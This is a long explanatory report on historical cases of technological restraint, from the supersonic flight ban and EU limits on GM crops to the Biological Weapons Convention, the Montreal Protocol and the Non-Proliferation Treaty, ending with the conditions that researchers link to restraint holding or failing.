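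The ban restricted Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, mostly to ocean crossings. Only 14 entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. Airlines, manufacturers and passengers would have gained most of the value of supersonic flights over land, because a traveller in a hurry will pay a higher fare. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much they lost. For a sense of scale, if a million passengers a year had each paid an extra $500 to cross the country in half the time, airlines would have earned another $500 million a year, before paying for the extra fuel. That figure is far less than the estimates for nuclear power.

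The ban probably isn't what stopped supersonic travel in the 1970s. In January 1973, shortly before the ban took effect, Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde, although they knew the FAA had proposed the ban. Oil prices then quadrupled within about a year, and Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. The Soviet Union allowed its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, to fly over land, but the plane carried passengers for only about seven months because it was unreliable and expensive.

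The ban probably did more harm later. Because it limited speed rather than noise, even a quieter aircraft could not fly across the United States at supersonic speed, which removed much of the reason to develop one. Companies could not easily move the business abroad, since many other countries had similar restrictions and the American market was too large to lose.

In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound over California and reported that no audible boom reached the ground. In June President Trump ordered the FAA to replace the speed limit with a noise standard. The ban therefore was not what held back Concorde's generation of airliners, but it plausibly did hold back the quieter aircraft that engineers might have developed from the 1990s onwards.

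### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted, for example to make the plant poisonous to insects. The European Union (EU) approved several in the 1990s. In June 1999 several governments, including France's and Italy's, announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law declared a moratorium. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals.

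The EU resumed approving GM crops, mostly for import. Since 2015 national governments have been able to ban the growing of approved GM crops, and more than half have done so. Farmers in the EU still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize first approved in 1998, and nearly all of it is in Spain and Portugal.

This maize provides good evidence that regulation caused the halt in planting. French farmers planted about 22,000 hectares of it in 2007 and stopped when their government banned it in 2008, while farmers across the border in Spain continued. The French farmers had evidently wanted the crop, so the ban passes the test. Regulation was not the only obstacle to GM food, however. European supermarkets had begun removing GM ingredients from their own products in the late 1990s because customers distrusted them.

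Researchers at the University of Reading estimated in 2011 that European farmers were forgoing between €443 million and €929 million a year by not growing genetically modified (GM) crops. Seed companies would also have profited, but shoppers would have noticed little difference in price, so few voters had a reason to demand the crops. According to a 2022 estimate, if Europe had grown GM crops as widely as the United States, higher yields would have reduced the need to clear land elsewhere and so avoided emissions equal to about 7.5% of those from European farming. That figure depends heavily on how farmers in other countries would have responded.

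Farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina adopted GM crops on a huge scale, and Europe imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year, most of it GM, to feed its animals. The EU therefore restricted growing the crops far more than using them. Research also moved out of Europe. Applications for European field trials fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001, and in 2012 the German company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

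Gene editing reopened the question because it can change a plant's own genes without inserting any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the GM rules. In December 2025 negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament reached a provisional agreement to treat many of these plants much like conventional ones if breeders could have produced the same changes by older methods. Plants altered to tolerate herbicides would not qualify. The new rules would apply only two years after the law enters into force, so gene-edited crops still need GM approval for now.

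### Research on cooling the planet

Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth by putting particles that reflect sunlight into the upper atmosphere. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 lowered the Earth's average temperature by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. Aircraft could release similar particles deliberately. AI Impacts estimates that this form of geoengineering could provide benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

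These are estimates of future benefits if the method works, and it might change rainfall or have other harmful effects. Restraint has so far mostly affected research, so people have lost knowledge, which could become very valuable if warming turns out to be severe. No company could have captured most of the benefit, because a cooler climate would reach everyone whether or not they paid. A government could gain enough to justify the expense, but it might also be blamed for every drought that followed.

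Scientists were the first to restrain geoengineering research. Many avoided it because they feared it would weaken support for cutting emissions, until the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen called for research in 2006. AI Impacts reports that the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years, though most of this work used computer models or old data. Its claim that opponents have effectively prevented research is therefore too broad.

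Opponents did stop outdoor experiments. A Harvard team planned to test its equipment on a balloon over northern Sweden in 2021 and later to release a small amount of reflective dust. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected. The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. Opponents often argue that nobody has shown the method to be safe. AI Impacts replies that the evidence is missing partly because opponents have blocked small experiments that could provide it.

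The Harvard experiment would probably have gone ahead without the opposition, but no law had banned it. It is therefore a good example of restraint by a profession and by campaigners rather than of a government halt. Governments have become more involved as the work has moved elsewhere. After an American start-up released balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022, Mexico's government announced a ban. In 2025, Florida banned such releases, while a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments.

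### Trials that deliberately infect volunteers

To test a vaccine, researchers usually give it to thousands of people, give others a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately expose volunteers to the germ. They need far fewer people and can get an answer in weeks, but they have to harm some healthy volunteers.

Ethics boards decide whether a challenge trial may go ahead. In the United States, they get their legal authority from a 1974 law passed after the Tuskegee scandal, in which government researchers left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A board faces severe criticism if it approves a trial and a volunteer dies, but if it rejects the trial, hardly anyone blames it for the deaths that a faster vaccine would have prevented. AI Impacts thinks this imbalance explains much of the boards' caution. Challenge trials have been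 unusual but not forbidden. AI Impacts counts at least 60 worldwide between 1970 and 2018, and a later review found 308 since 1980, with no deaths.

AI Impacts' largest estimate is for COVID-19. The group suggests that challenge trials could have sped up vaccines by more than a month, and it puts the loss at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives. That range is possible, since the world was reporting more than 10,000 COVID deaths a day, or over 300,000 a month, in the winter of 2020–21. But the upper end is possible only if factories could also have delivered vaccines earlier. If production was what limited supply, earlier approval would have released only the doses already in storage.

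Almost all of this benefit would have gone to the public. Pfizer and Moderna could expect to sell every dose they made whether approval came in November or December, so they had little reason to fight for a faster and more controversial method. Tens of thousands of people volunteered, but they could not start a trial without a vaccine maker, a laboratory and a regulator willing to accept the results.

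Practical work, as well as ethical caution, delayed COVID challenge trials. Researchers first had to grow a suitable strain of the virus and find a safe dose. The British government announced its support for a challenge trial in October 2020, and scientists in London infected the first volunteers in March 2021, three months after Britain approved a vaccine. Meanwhile, the virus was spreading so fast that ordinary trials produced results quickly. Challenge trials in young, healthy volunteers also could not have shown how well a vaccine protected old people. Ethics rules probably made challenge trials rarer after 1974, but it is much less certain that they delayed the COVID vaccines.

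Other countries did not use challenge studies to get ahead in developing COVID vaccines. Russia and China approved vaccines in the summer of 2020 without waiting for the results of large trials. Britain later ran more COVID challenge studies, mainly to learn how infection develops.

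## Which dangerous technologies have states given up by agreement?

When one country restricts a technology on its own, others can carry on with it, as American farmers did with GM crops. States have sometimes tried to prevent this by agreeing to give up a technology. These agreements usually cover a weapon, a product or one use of a method, and hardly ever a whole field of science, while research on the underlying science continues. How easily other states can detect cheating depends largely on what the agreement covers.

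### Biological weapons

By the late 1960s the United States had biological weapons that probably worked. In trials over the Pacific, with monkeys as test subjects, an aircraft had spread germs over a very large area. President Richard Nixon gave the weapons up anyway on 25 November 1969. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons and required the defence secretary to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. Scientists could continue defensive research, including any study of offensive methods that they needed to design a defence. Nixon kept chemical weapons, to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if they did.

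The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. Germs take days to disable an enemy and can drift with the wind, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons are also cheap, so their acceptance would have favoured poorer states.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* describes it as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and lists 189 member states. Members may keep dangerous germs for vaccines, medicine and defence, so whether a flask of anthrax is legal depends on its owner's purpose. The convention does not provide for inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations (UN) Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

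The Soviet government had decided to expand its biological weapons programme before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. The new programme would use genetic engineering to make germs more useful as weapons than natural strains. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political body, was its main scientific advocate. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov seems to have concluded that only a military programme would attract enough money for it to catch up. Former colleagues remembered him saying that the party would refuse to fund ten drugs but would fully support one weapon, though Zilinskas allows that the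 remark may be apocryphal.

Some Soviet officials thought biological weapons were pointless for a country with a growing nuclear arsenal, much as the Americans did. They lost the argument, partly because their opponents could say the United States was cheating. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that secret American work continued. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research, and complained that the tour was superficial. American intelligence had encouraged the suspicion. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says the US government ran a deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied it had a clandestine programme. Inspections might have eased Soviet fears, but they would not have met Ovchinnikov's need for money.

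Ken Alibek, a senior scientist who defected in 1992, estimated that about 70,000 people worked on the Soviet programme. Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, counts 47 facilities outside the defence ministry, many of them under Biopreparat, ostensibly a civilian drug company. By 1987 these facilities could produce 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week if ordered to. Because the convention made the work illegal, Soviet officials classified it even more highly than nuclear weapons.

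Other countries had one good chance to see the cheating. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory. When the United States made that accusation in 1980, some allies and independent experts doubted it. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported President Boris Yeltsin's admission that military researchers were responsible. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) settled the question 15 years late by mapping where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and animals had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

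Defectors revealed the rest in 1989 and 1992. Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992, and many of the laboratories lost much of their staff for lack of money. One centre, at Obolensk, lost 54% between 1990 and 1996. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have again said that the Soviet work was purely defensive. Zilinskas thinks that parts of the offensive programme survive, but outsiders cannot check because the military institutes remain closed.

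The American programme therefore passes the tests for a halt, but the convention did not cause it, because Nixon had ordered the halt more than two years earlier. The convention failed for about twenty years to persuade the Soviet government to end its programme. It may have discouraged other countries from starting one, and hardly any government now defends having such weapons, but nobody can count the programmes it prevented. Iraq, which had signed the convention without ratifying it, made anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War.

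Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have never agreed on inspections, and in 2001 the United States withdrew its support from the main attempt to add them. They were still negotiating verification in August 2026, with a review conference due in 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). In December the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the negotiators that they still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

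### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the loss.

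The first targets were modest, but governments tightened them as the evidence improved:

| Agreement | Target for CFCs in richer countries | Target in developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve use by 1999 | The same cuts, ten years later |
| London, 1990 | End use by 2000 | End use by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End use by 1996 | End use by 2010 |

Members of the Montreal Protocol could not buy CFCs from countries that stayed out, and later could not sell CFCs to them, so a factory that moved to a non-member to escape the rules would have lost most of its customers. In response to the complaint that richer countries had caused the damage to the ozone layer, a fund began paying developing countries in 1990 for the extra cost of switching to substitutes. It has since approved more than $4 billion. China and India joined only after richer countries had promised the money.

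Many of the substitutes often credited with the protocol's success were not ready in 1987. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for them around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. It said in 1986 that it could have substitutes in about five years if there was a market for them, which the protocol then created. Some users found cheaper solutions. Electronics companies, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water or redesigned their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning.

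The legal scholar Cass Sunstein emphasises national self-interest in an essay excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. He argues that the United States would have gained by complying with the Montreal Protocol even if no other country had. An official American estimate from 1988 put the cost to the country at about $21 billion and the benefit at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoiding deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had acted alone, the benefit would still have been about $1.4 trillion. These figures depend on how the analysts valued lives far in the future, but the benefit would exceed the cost even if they had overstated the benefit fiftyfold. Agreements are usually hard to reach because each country does best by cheating while the others comply, but the most important country therefore had little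 reason to cheat. Other governments took longer to see an agreement as in their interest, and Britain at first called the problem greatly exaggerated.

World production of CFCs fell from about a million tonnes a year in the mid-1980s to almost nothing by 2010. Countries have phased out about 98% of the chemicals the Montreal Protocol covers, compared with 1990 levels. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

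The gases are also unusually easy to monitor, because they mix through the atmosphere and anyone with the right instruments can measure them from another country. In 2018 American government scientists reported that annual emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so at least one was either hiding production or unaware of it. Environmental investigators found Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 other scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and global emissions returned to about their earlier level in 2019.

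The cheating took several years to detect, but it did not last long once it was public. Foreign inspectors did not have to enter any factories to identify the region responsible. Chinese officials also had little reason to protect the foam makers, who were saving a modest amount of money and embarrassing the country.

The Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, though a competent chemical company would still know how to make them. It allowed exceptions for uses such as asthma inhalers, and for chemicals that factories turn into something else. Many companies switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well. By the tests used here, the protocol is one of the clearest cases of a global halt, because CFCs worked well and were profitable when governments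 intervened.

### Why international control of the atom failed

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government proposed giving them up. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written by an official committee, had set out a plan for a UN Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own and operate every uranium mine and every plant that made fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. It would also run its own reactors, research both weapons and peaceful uses, and license and inspect power plants in each country.

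This design avoided the need to judge intent, a problem that later undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. If no country could lawfully own a uranium mine or an enrichment plant, owning one would be a violation in itself, and inspectors would not have to work out what the owner intended.

Such a plan would have been unthinkable a few years earlier. According to a history of the period quoted by AI Safety Fundamentals, politicians were willing to consider it because of the horror of the war and the widespread belief that any future war would destroy whole cities. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN in June 1946, added a provision that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

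The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether to set up controls or destroy the bombs first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. In the meantime, the Soviet Union would have no bomb and would have to open its territory to inspectors. The Soviet government wanted every country to ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss controls afterwards, which would have left the United States disarmed with no way of knowing what the Soviet Union was building. A UN commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. Soviet scientists exploded their first bomb in August 1949.

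Hatz reviews several explanations for the failure of the Baruch Plan. Support weakened as the Cold War began, and governments disliked giving so much authority to an international body. American secrecy and domestic politics made the plan worse. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she discusses, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. That suspicion was reasonable whatever Baruch intended, because American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb after dismantling the last one, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop before building any. But Stalin was already running a crash programme to build a bomb and was deeply hostile to foreign inspectors, so a fairer plan might have failed too.

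### Nuclear test bans

Later agreements required less of governments. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and other countries could detect such tests from a distance. The three governments kept the right to test underground because they could not agree on how to distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union offered two or three.

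The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China refused to sign it and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. It did little to slow weapons development. Of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, about three-quarters took place underground, most of them after 1963. The superpowers lost little by giving up atmospheric tests, since they could learn most of what they wanted from underground ones.

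A 1996 treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force because the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification is required have not ratified it. Even so, North Korea was the only country that openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025. A worldwide network of stations monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles. In 2006 it detected North Korea's first test, which was less than a tenth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The established nuclear powers kept their weapons and maintained them using computer simulations, experiments and data from earlier tests. A country that has never tested a bomb gives up more by complying, because it has no test data of its own.

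### Keeping the number of nuclear states small

In 1960, presidential candidate John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might be able to build nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. Only five had tested one by then. In 1963, as president, he feared there might be as many as 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) counts ten states that have ever acquired nuclear weapons, though dozens have been capable of it. South Africa dismantled its arsenal, which leaves nine. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

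The main agreement behind this result is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five powers promise to pursue disarmament in good faith. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb. Unlike Baruch's plan, the treaty did not require either superpower to give up any weapons immediately.

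Kennedy's forecasts are a poor measure of how much the treaty achieved, because he was describing what countries might be able to do, to persuade people that action was needed. Many of those countries might never have wanted a bomb, and some had an American promise of protection instead. A survey reprinted by AI Safety Fundamentals lists such alliances, along with export controls, sanctions and inspections, as ways of discouraging proliferation, and says the decisive reason may differ from one country to another.

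Sweden gave up nuclear weapons for a combination of reasons. It had a serious weapons programme in the 1950s and enough expertise to build a bomb. Its politicians postponed the decision, partly because a bomb would have taken money from the rest of the armed forces and partly because the public turned against it. Meanwhile, defence scientists did much of the relevant research as a study of how to protect the country from nuclear attack. By the time Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, it had nearly decided against the bomb. The treaty confirmed that decision and made it harder to reverse.

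Countries that give up nuclear weapons can keep most of the science and even some of the most sensitive equipment. In the 1950s the United States spread civilian nuclear technology through its Atoms for Peace programme. Vermeer says the programme probably sped up proliferation but also produced important parts of the system that limits it. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

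Inspectors look for cheating mainly by keeping accounts of fissile material. The IAEA assumes that a country needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium for a first bomb. At a small research reactor, inspectors can count the fuel rods. A large commercial plant may separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and if inspectors can measure that only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. They therefore also rely on cameras, seals and checks on how the plant operates.

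Inspectors can also miss facilities that a government does not declare. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member of the treaty, and its full extent became clear only after the 1991 war. The IAEA then obtained wider powers in countries that agreed to them. Libya abandoned a secret programme voluntarily, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Some governments have enforced the rule by military force. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites in Iran.

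Complying with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is little burden for most members beyond the inspections, because they did not want a bomb or could rely on an ally that had one. A country with a dangerous neighbour and no such ally gives up much more. The five recognised nuclear powers gave up very little. The world still has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from a peak of about 70,000 in the 1980s. The treaty has probably helped keep many countries from developing nuclear weapons, but it has not halted the technology itself.

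### The Asilomar pause

Scientists have sometimes tried to restrain their own research before governments did. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing work on nuclear fission because he feared Germany would use it to build a bomb. A team in Paris published anyway. Hatz cites a study that found Szilard's efforts had at best limited or ambiguous success, though they probably helped lead to later censorship.

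Biologists did better in the 1970s, after they learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some worried that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments. Academic and industrial laboratories complied, all of them according to Berg. In February 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments that might be more dangerous.

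The pause lasted about eight months and applied only to some experiments. It required little sacrifice, since everyone expected it to end and no company yet had a product to sell. The scientists used the time to agree on precautions, which they could do without knowing exactly how dangerous the work was. Within four years, scientists had used the method to make human insulin. Many of the dangers turned out to be much smaller than the biologists had feared, and the American government relaxed its rules.

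A laboratory could have broken the pause without outsiders noticing. The pause held because the field was small, scientists depended on one another's good opinion, and anyone who published a forbidden experiment would have exposed themselves. Secret military work was not subject to that pressure. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus, although their government had already secretly ordered the use of the same techniques for weapons.

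### Cloning and gene-edited children

In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell and the only success in 277 attempts. Many countries soon banned reproductive cloning, the creation of a child who is a genetic copy of someone else, and a European treaty banning it followed in 1998. The UN adopted a declaration in 2005, but it has no legal force because governments disagreed about whether to also ban cloning human embryos for research. The United States has no federal law that specifically bans reproductive cloning, though some states do.

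Laboratories still use and develop cloning techniques. They have cloned dogs, horses and monkeys, and in 2013 an American team obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. No one has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. There is so little demand for cloning people that states gave up almost nothing by banning it.

Editing human embryos may be harder to give up by agreement because more people could want it. CRISPR, a gene-editing method developed by 2013, lets scientists change DNA cheaply and precisely. Changes to an embryo can pass to all later generations, and scientists soon called for a moratorium on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from the experiment was born in 2019. The children's fathers had HIV, but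 doctors could already safely prevent the children from catching the virus, so the experiment exposed them to unknown risks for little medical benefit.

He had broken Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made such experiments a crime. Vermeer counts the births as a failure of governance because several scientists, some of them abroad, had known about his plans and did not stop him. Outsiders learned of the experiment only because He wanted recognition. A fertility clinic that kept quiet might escape notice, since an edited child looks like any other and nobody routinely checks.

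After the births, prominent scientists proposed a global moratorium, with each country voluntarily refusing approval. Others thought it unnecessary or unhelpful. In 2020 an international commission of scientific academies instead listed conditions that researchers would have to meet before any country allowed a trial.

In 2026 the norm against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo rests mainly on national laws. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies forbade the practice, a few with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. Since 2015 the US Congress has used budget laws to stop regulators from considering applications to try it. Governments still allow related treatments. Doctors can edit a patient's own blood cells to treat sickle cell disease, a change that the patient's children do not inherit. Britain allows a procedure that replaces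 an embryo's mitochondria, which carry a small amount of DNA, and doctors there reported eight births from it in 2025.

Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so for now the ban on editing matters little to them. It would matter more if editing became safe and could protect children from common diseases, or if parents came to believe it could make their children more intelligent. In 2025, gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on inherited edits, and the American start-up Preventive announced about $30 million in funding from investors to study whether doctors could make such edits safely. Because the rules are national, a company that wanted to go further could look for a country without a clear ban, much as inventors in Mokyr's account of Europe moved to whichever state would accept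 them.

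## What separates the cases where restraint held from those where it failed?

Bans on human cloning have held for about a generation, while Britain's export bans on machinery were evaded from the start. Several researchers have compared cases like these to find out why some restraint lasts. Restraint here means any deliberate holding back of a technology by a government, a profession or a group of states.

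### How researchers chose their cases

AI Impacts has finished three case studies, on nuclear power, geoengineering and challenge trials. Restraint occurred in all three, so they cannot show what was missing where it failed. AI Impacts found candidate cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, then chose promising ones to study. Rick Korzekwa, who drew out the lessons for AI Impacts, admits that the writing is "somewhat more confident than my beliefs".

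Matthijs Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog covers many more cases, each in a line or two. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet computer network that a government committee cancelled, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas thinks states dropped some projects because of cost or bureaucratic infighting, and only a few because of real concern about risks, treaties or public pressure. He still thinks states have shown more restraint than their interests alone would predict. He describes the essay as work in progress, and confirming the motives he assigns would require a proper history of each case.

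A researcher who had taken part in AI protests spent a summer project studying earlier protests against six technologies: geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, CFCs and GM crops. The researcher spent two to four hours on each and estimated how much protest had raised the chance of particular outcomes. The estimates were 30 to 60 percentage points for the cancellation of the Harvard balloon experiment, 30 to 50 for Europe's moratorium on GM crops, 10 to 30 for Germany's nuclear phase-out and 1 to 15 for Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons.

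These figures are judgements, because nobody can observe how likely an event would have been without the protests. A reader also pointed out an error in the first version, which subtracted the chance without protest from 100%, as if protest had made the outcome certain. If protest raised the chance of a ban from 40% to 60%, its effect was 20 points, but the original formula would have given 60 points.

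*What does it take to ban a thing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the bans on CFCs, chemical weapons and child labour. It is the quickest of the comparisons, a summary of one serious article on each ban, each read once.

Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering for his RAND report mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI, but also because they differed from one another. His set is more useful for comparison because it includes a clear failure, the American controls on exporting encryption. These controls worked while academics and companies accepted the security reasons for them, but collapsed in the late 1990s after online commerce gave businesses a strong reason to want encryption products.

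Arms control researchers have the largest sets of cases. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed successes and failures from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties. They count an agreement as successful if it restrained what states did, even if some states broke it or it later collapsed. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, analysed a database of 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 at a two-day research event.

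### Seven conditions

The studies use different lists, but most of their explanations come down to seven conditions:

- who captures the technology's value
- whether a good substitute exists
- how many actors must comply
- whether others can see a violation
- how early restraint begins
- whether a warning shot has occurred
- whether one violation would defeat the purpose.

Value capture is the share of a technology's benefits that its maker or owner can keep. Korzekwa considers it the biggest reason to doubt that the three AI Impacts cases show strong resistance to temptation. If a technology might have brought society a trillion dollars, but no company or government could have kept more than ten billion, the temptation to develop it was much weaker than if one of them could have kept it all.

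For weapons, the corresponding factor is military value, which Scharre and Lamberth consider the most important influence on whether states want a limit. Most successful bans cover weapons that are not very effective. But a state also gains when its enemies give up a weapon, so it may accept a limit even on a useful one. In 1922 the main naval powers limited their battleships, then the most powerful ships afloat, largely to avoid an expensive arms race.

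A substitute reduces what people lose by complying with a ban and can turn a producer into a supporter of it. According to *What does it take to ban a thing*, CFCs made up a small part of their producers' revenue, and a company with a safer product could gain if the old one were banned for everyone.

Agreement is easier when few actors matter. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several successful arms treaties despite their hostility, because together they held most of the world's military power. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) adds that agreements are harder to maintain when one party's defection gives others a reason to defect.

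Which states sign a treaty matters more than how many do. In 2007 a group of states, frustrated that any country could block progress in the existing UN talks, began separate negotiations on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. They set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. The treaty attracted 111 states but not the United States, Russia or China, and Russia and Ukraine have since used the weapons. Wan and colleagues still regard it as a partial success because it made using the weapons damaging to the user's reputation.

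Visibility depends partly on whether the technology needs physical things that inspectors can count. Vermeer contrasts uranium and missiles, which states can track, with encryption software, which determined users obtained despite controls. The rule also has to be clear. "No gas" is easy to understand and check. Between the world wars, states agreed that submarines should get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it. But a submarine that surfaced to do so was easy to attack, and navies dropped the rule in the Second World War.

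States may refuse inspections even when they want an agreement, because information that proves a country's compliance can also reveal its weaknesses to an enemy. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on this point. Nearly 40% of the agreements that Wan and colleagues studied had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

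A formal model in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) shows how visibility and temptation combine. Each party complies until someone detects a violation, after which everyone abandons the agreement for good. Compliance is worthwhile if

(1 − *δ*) × *G* ≤ *δ* × *ψ* × *v*

Here *G* is what a party gains in one year by cheating while the others comply, and *v* is how much better off it is each year if everyone complies than if nobody does. The chance of detection is *ψ*, and *δ* is the weight the party gives to next year compared with this one. If *δ* is 0.9 and cheating gains twice as much as a year of the agreement is worth, a 22% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If cheating gains eight times as much, the chance has to be 89%. At ten times, even certain detection would not deter it. The model leaves out false alarms and outside penalties such as trade sanctions, which can deter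 cheating when the threat of the agreement collapsing would not.

Restraint is easier early in a technology's development. A young field may be small enough for its scientists to hold one another to a pause, as biologists did before Asilomar, and their norms can cross borders more easily than a national law. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger, argues that governments can stop innovation more easily than they can stop an existing technology from spreading. Most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and when regulation destroys one of these centres, it usually does not reappear in another country. Copying is much easier than innovating because the copier already knows that the technology works. Maas notes that states more readily abandoned projects that belonged to a single institution, faced a long and uncertain path, and offered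 nothing profitable to sell along the way.

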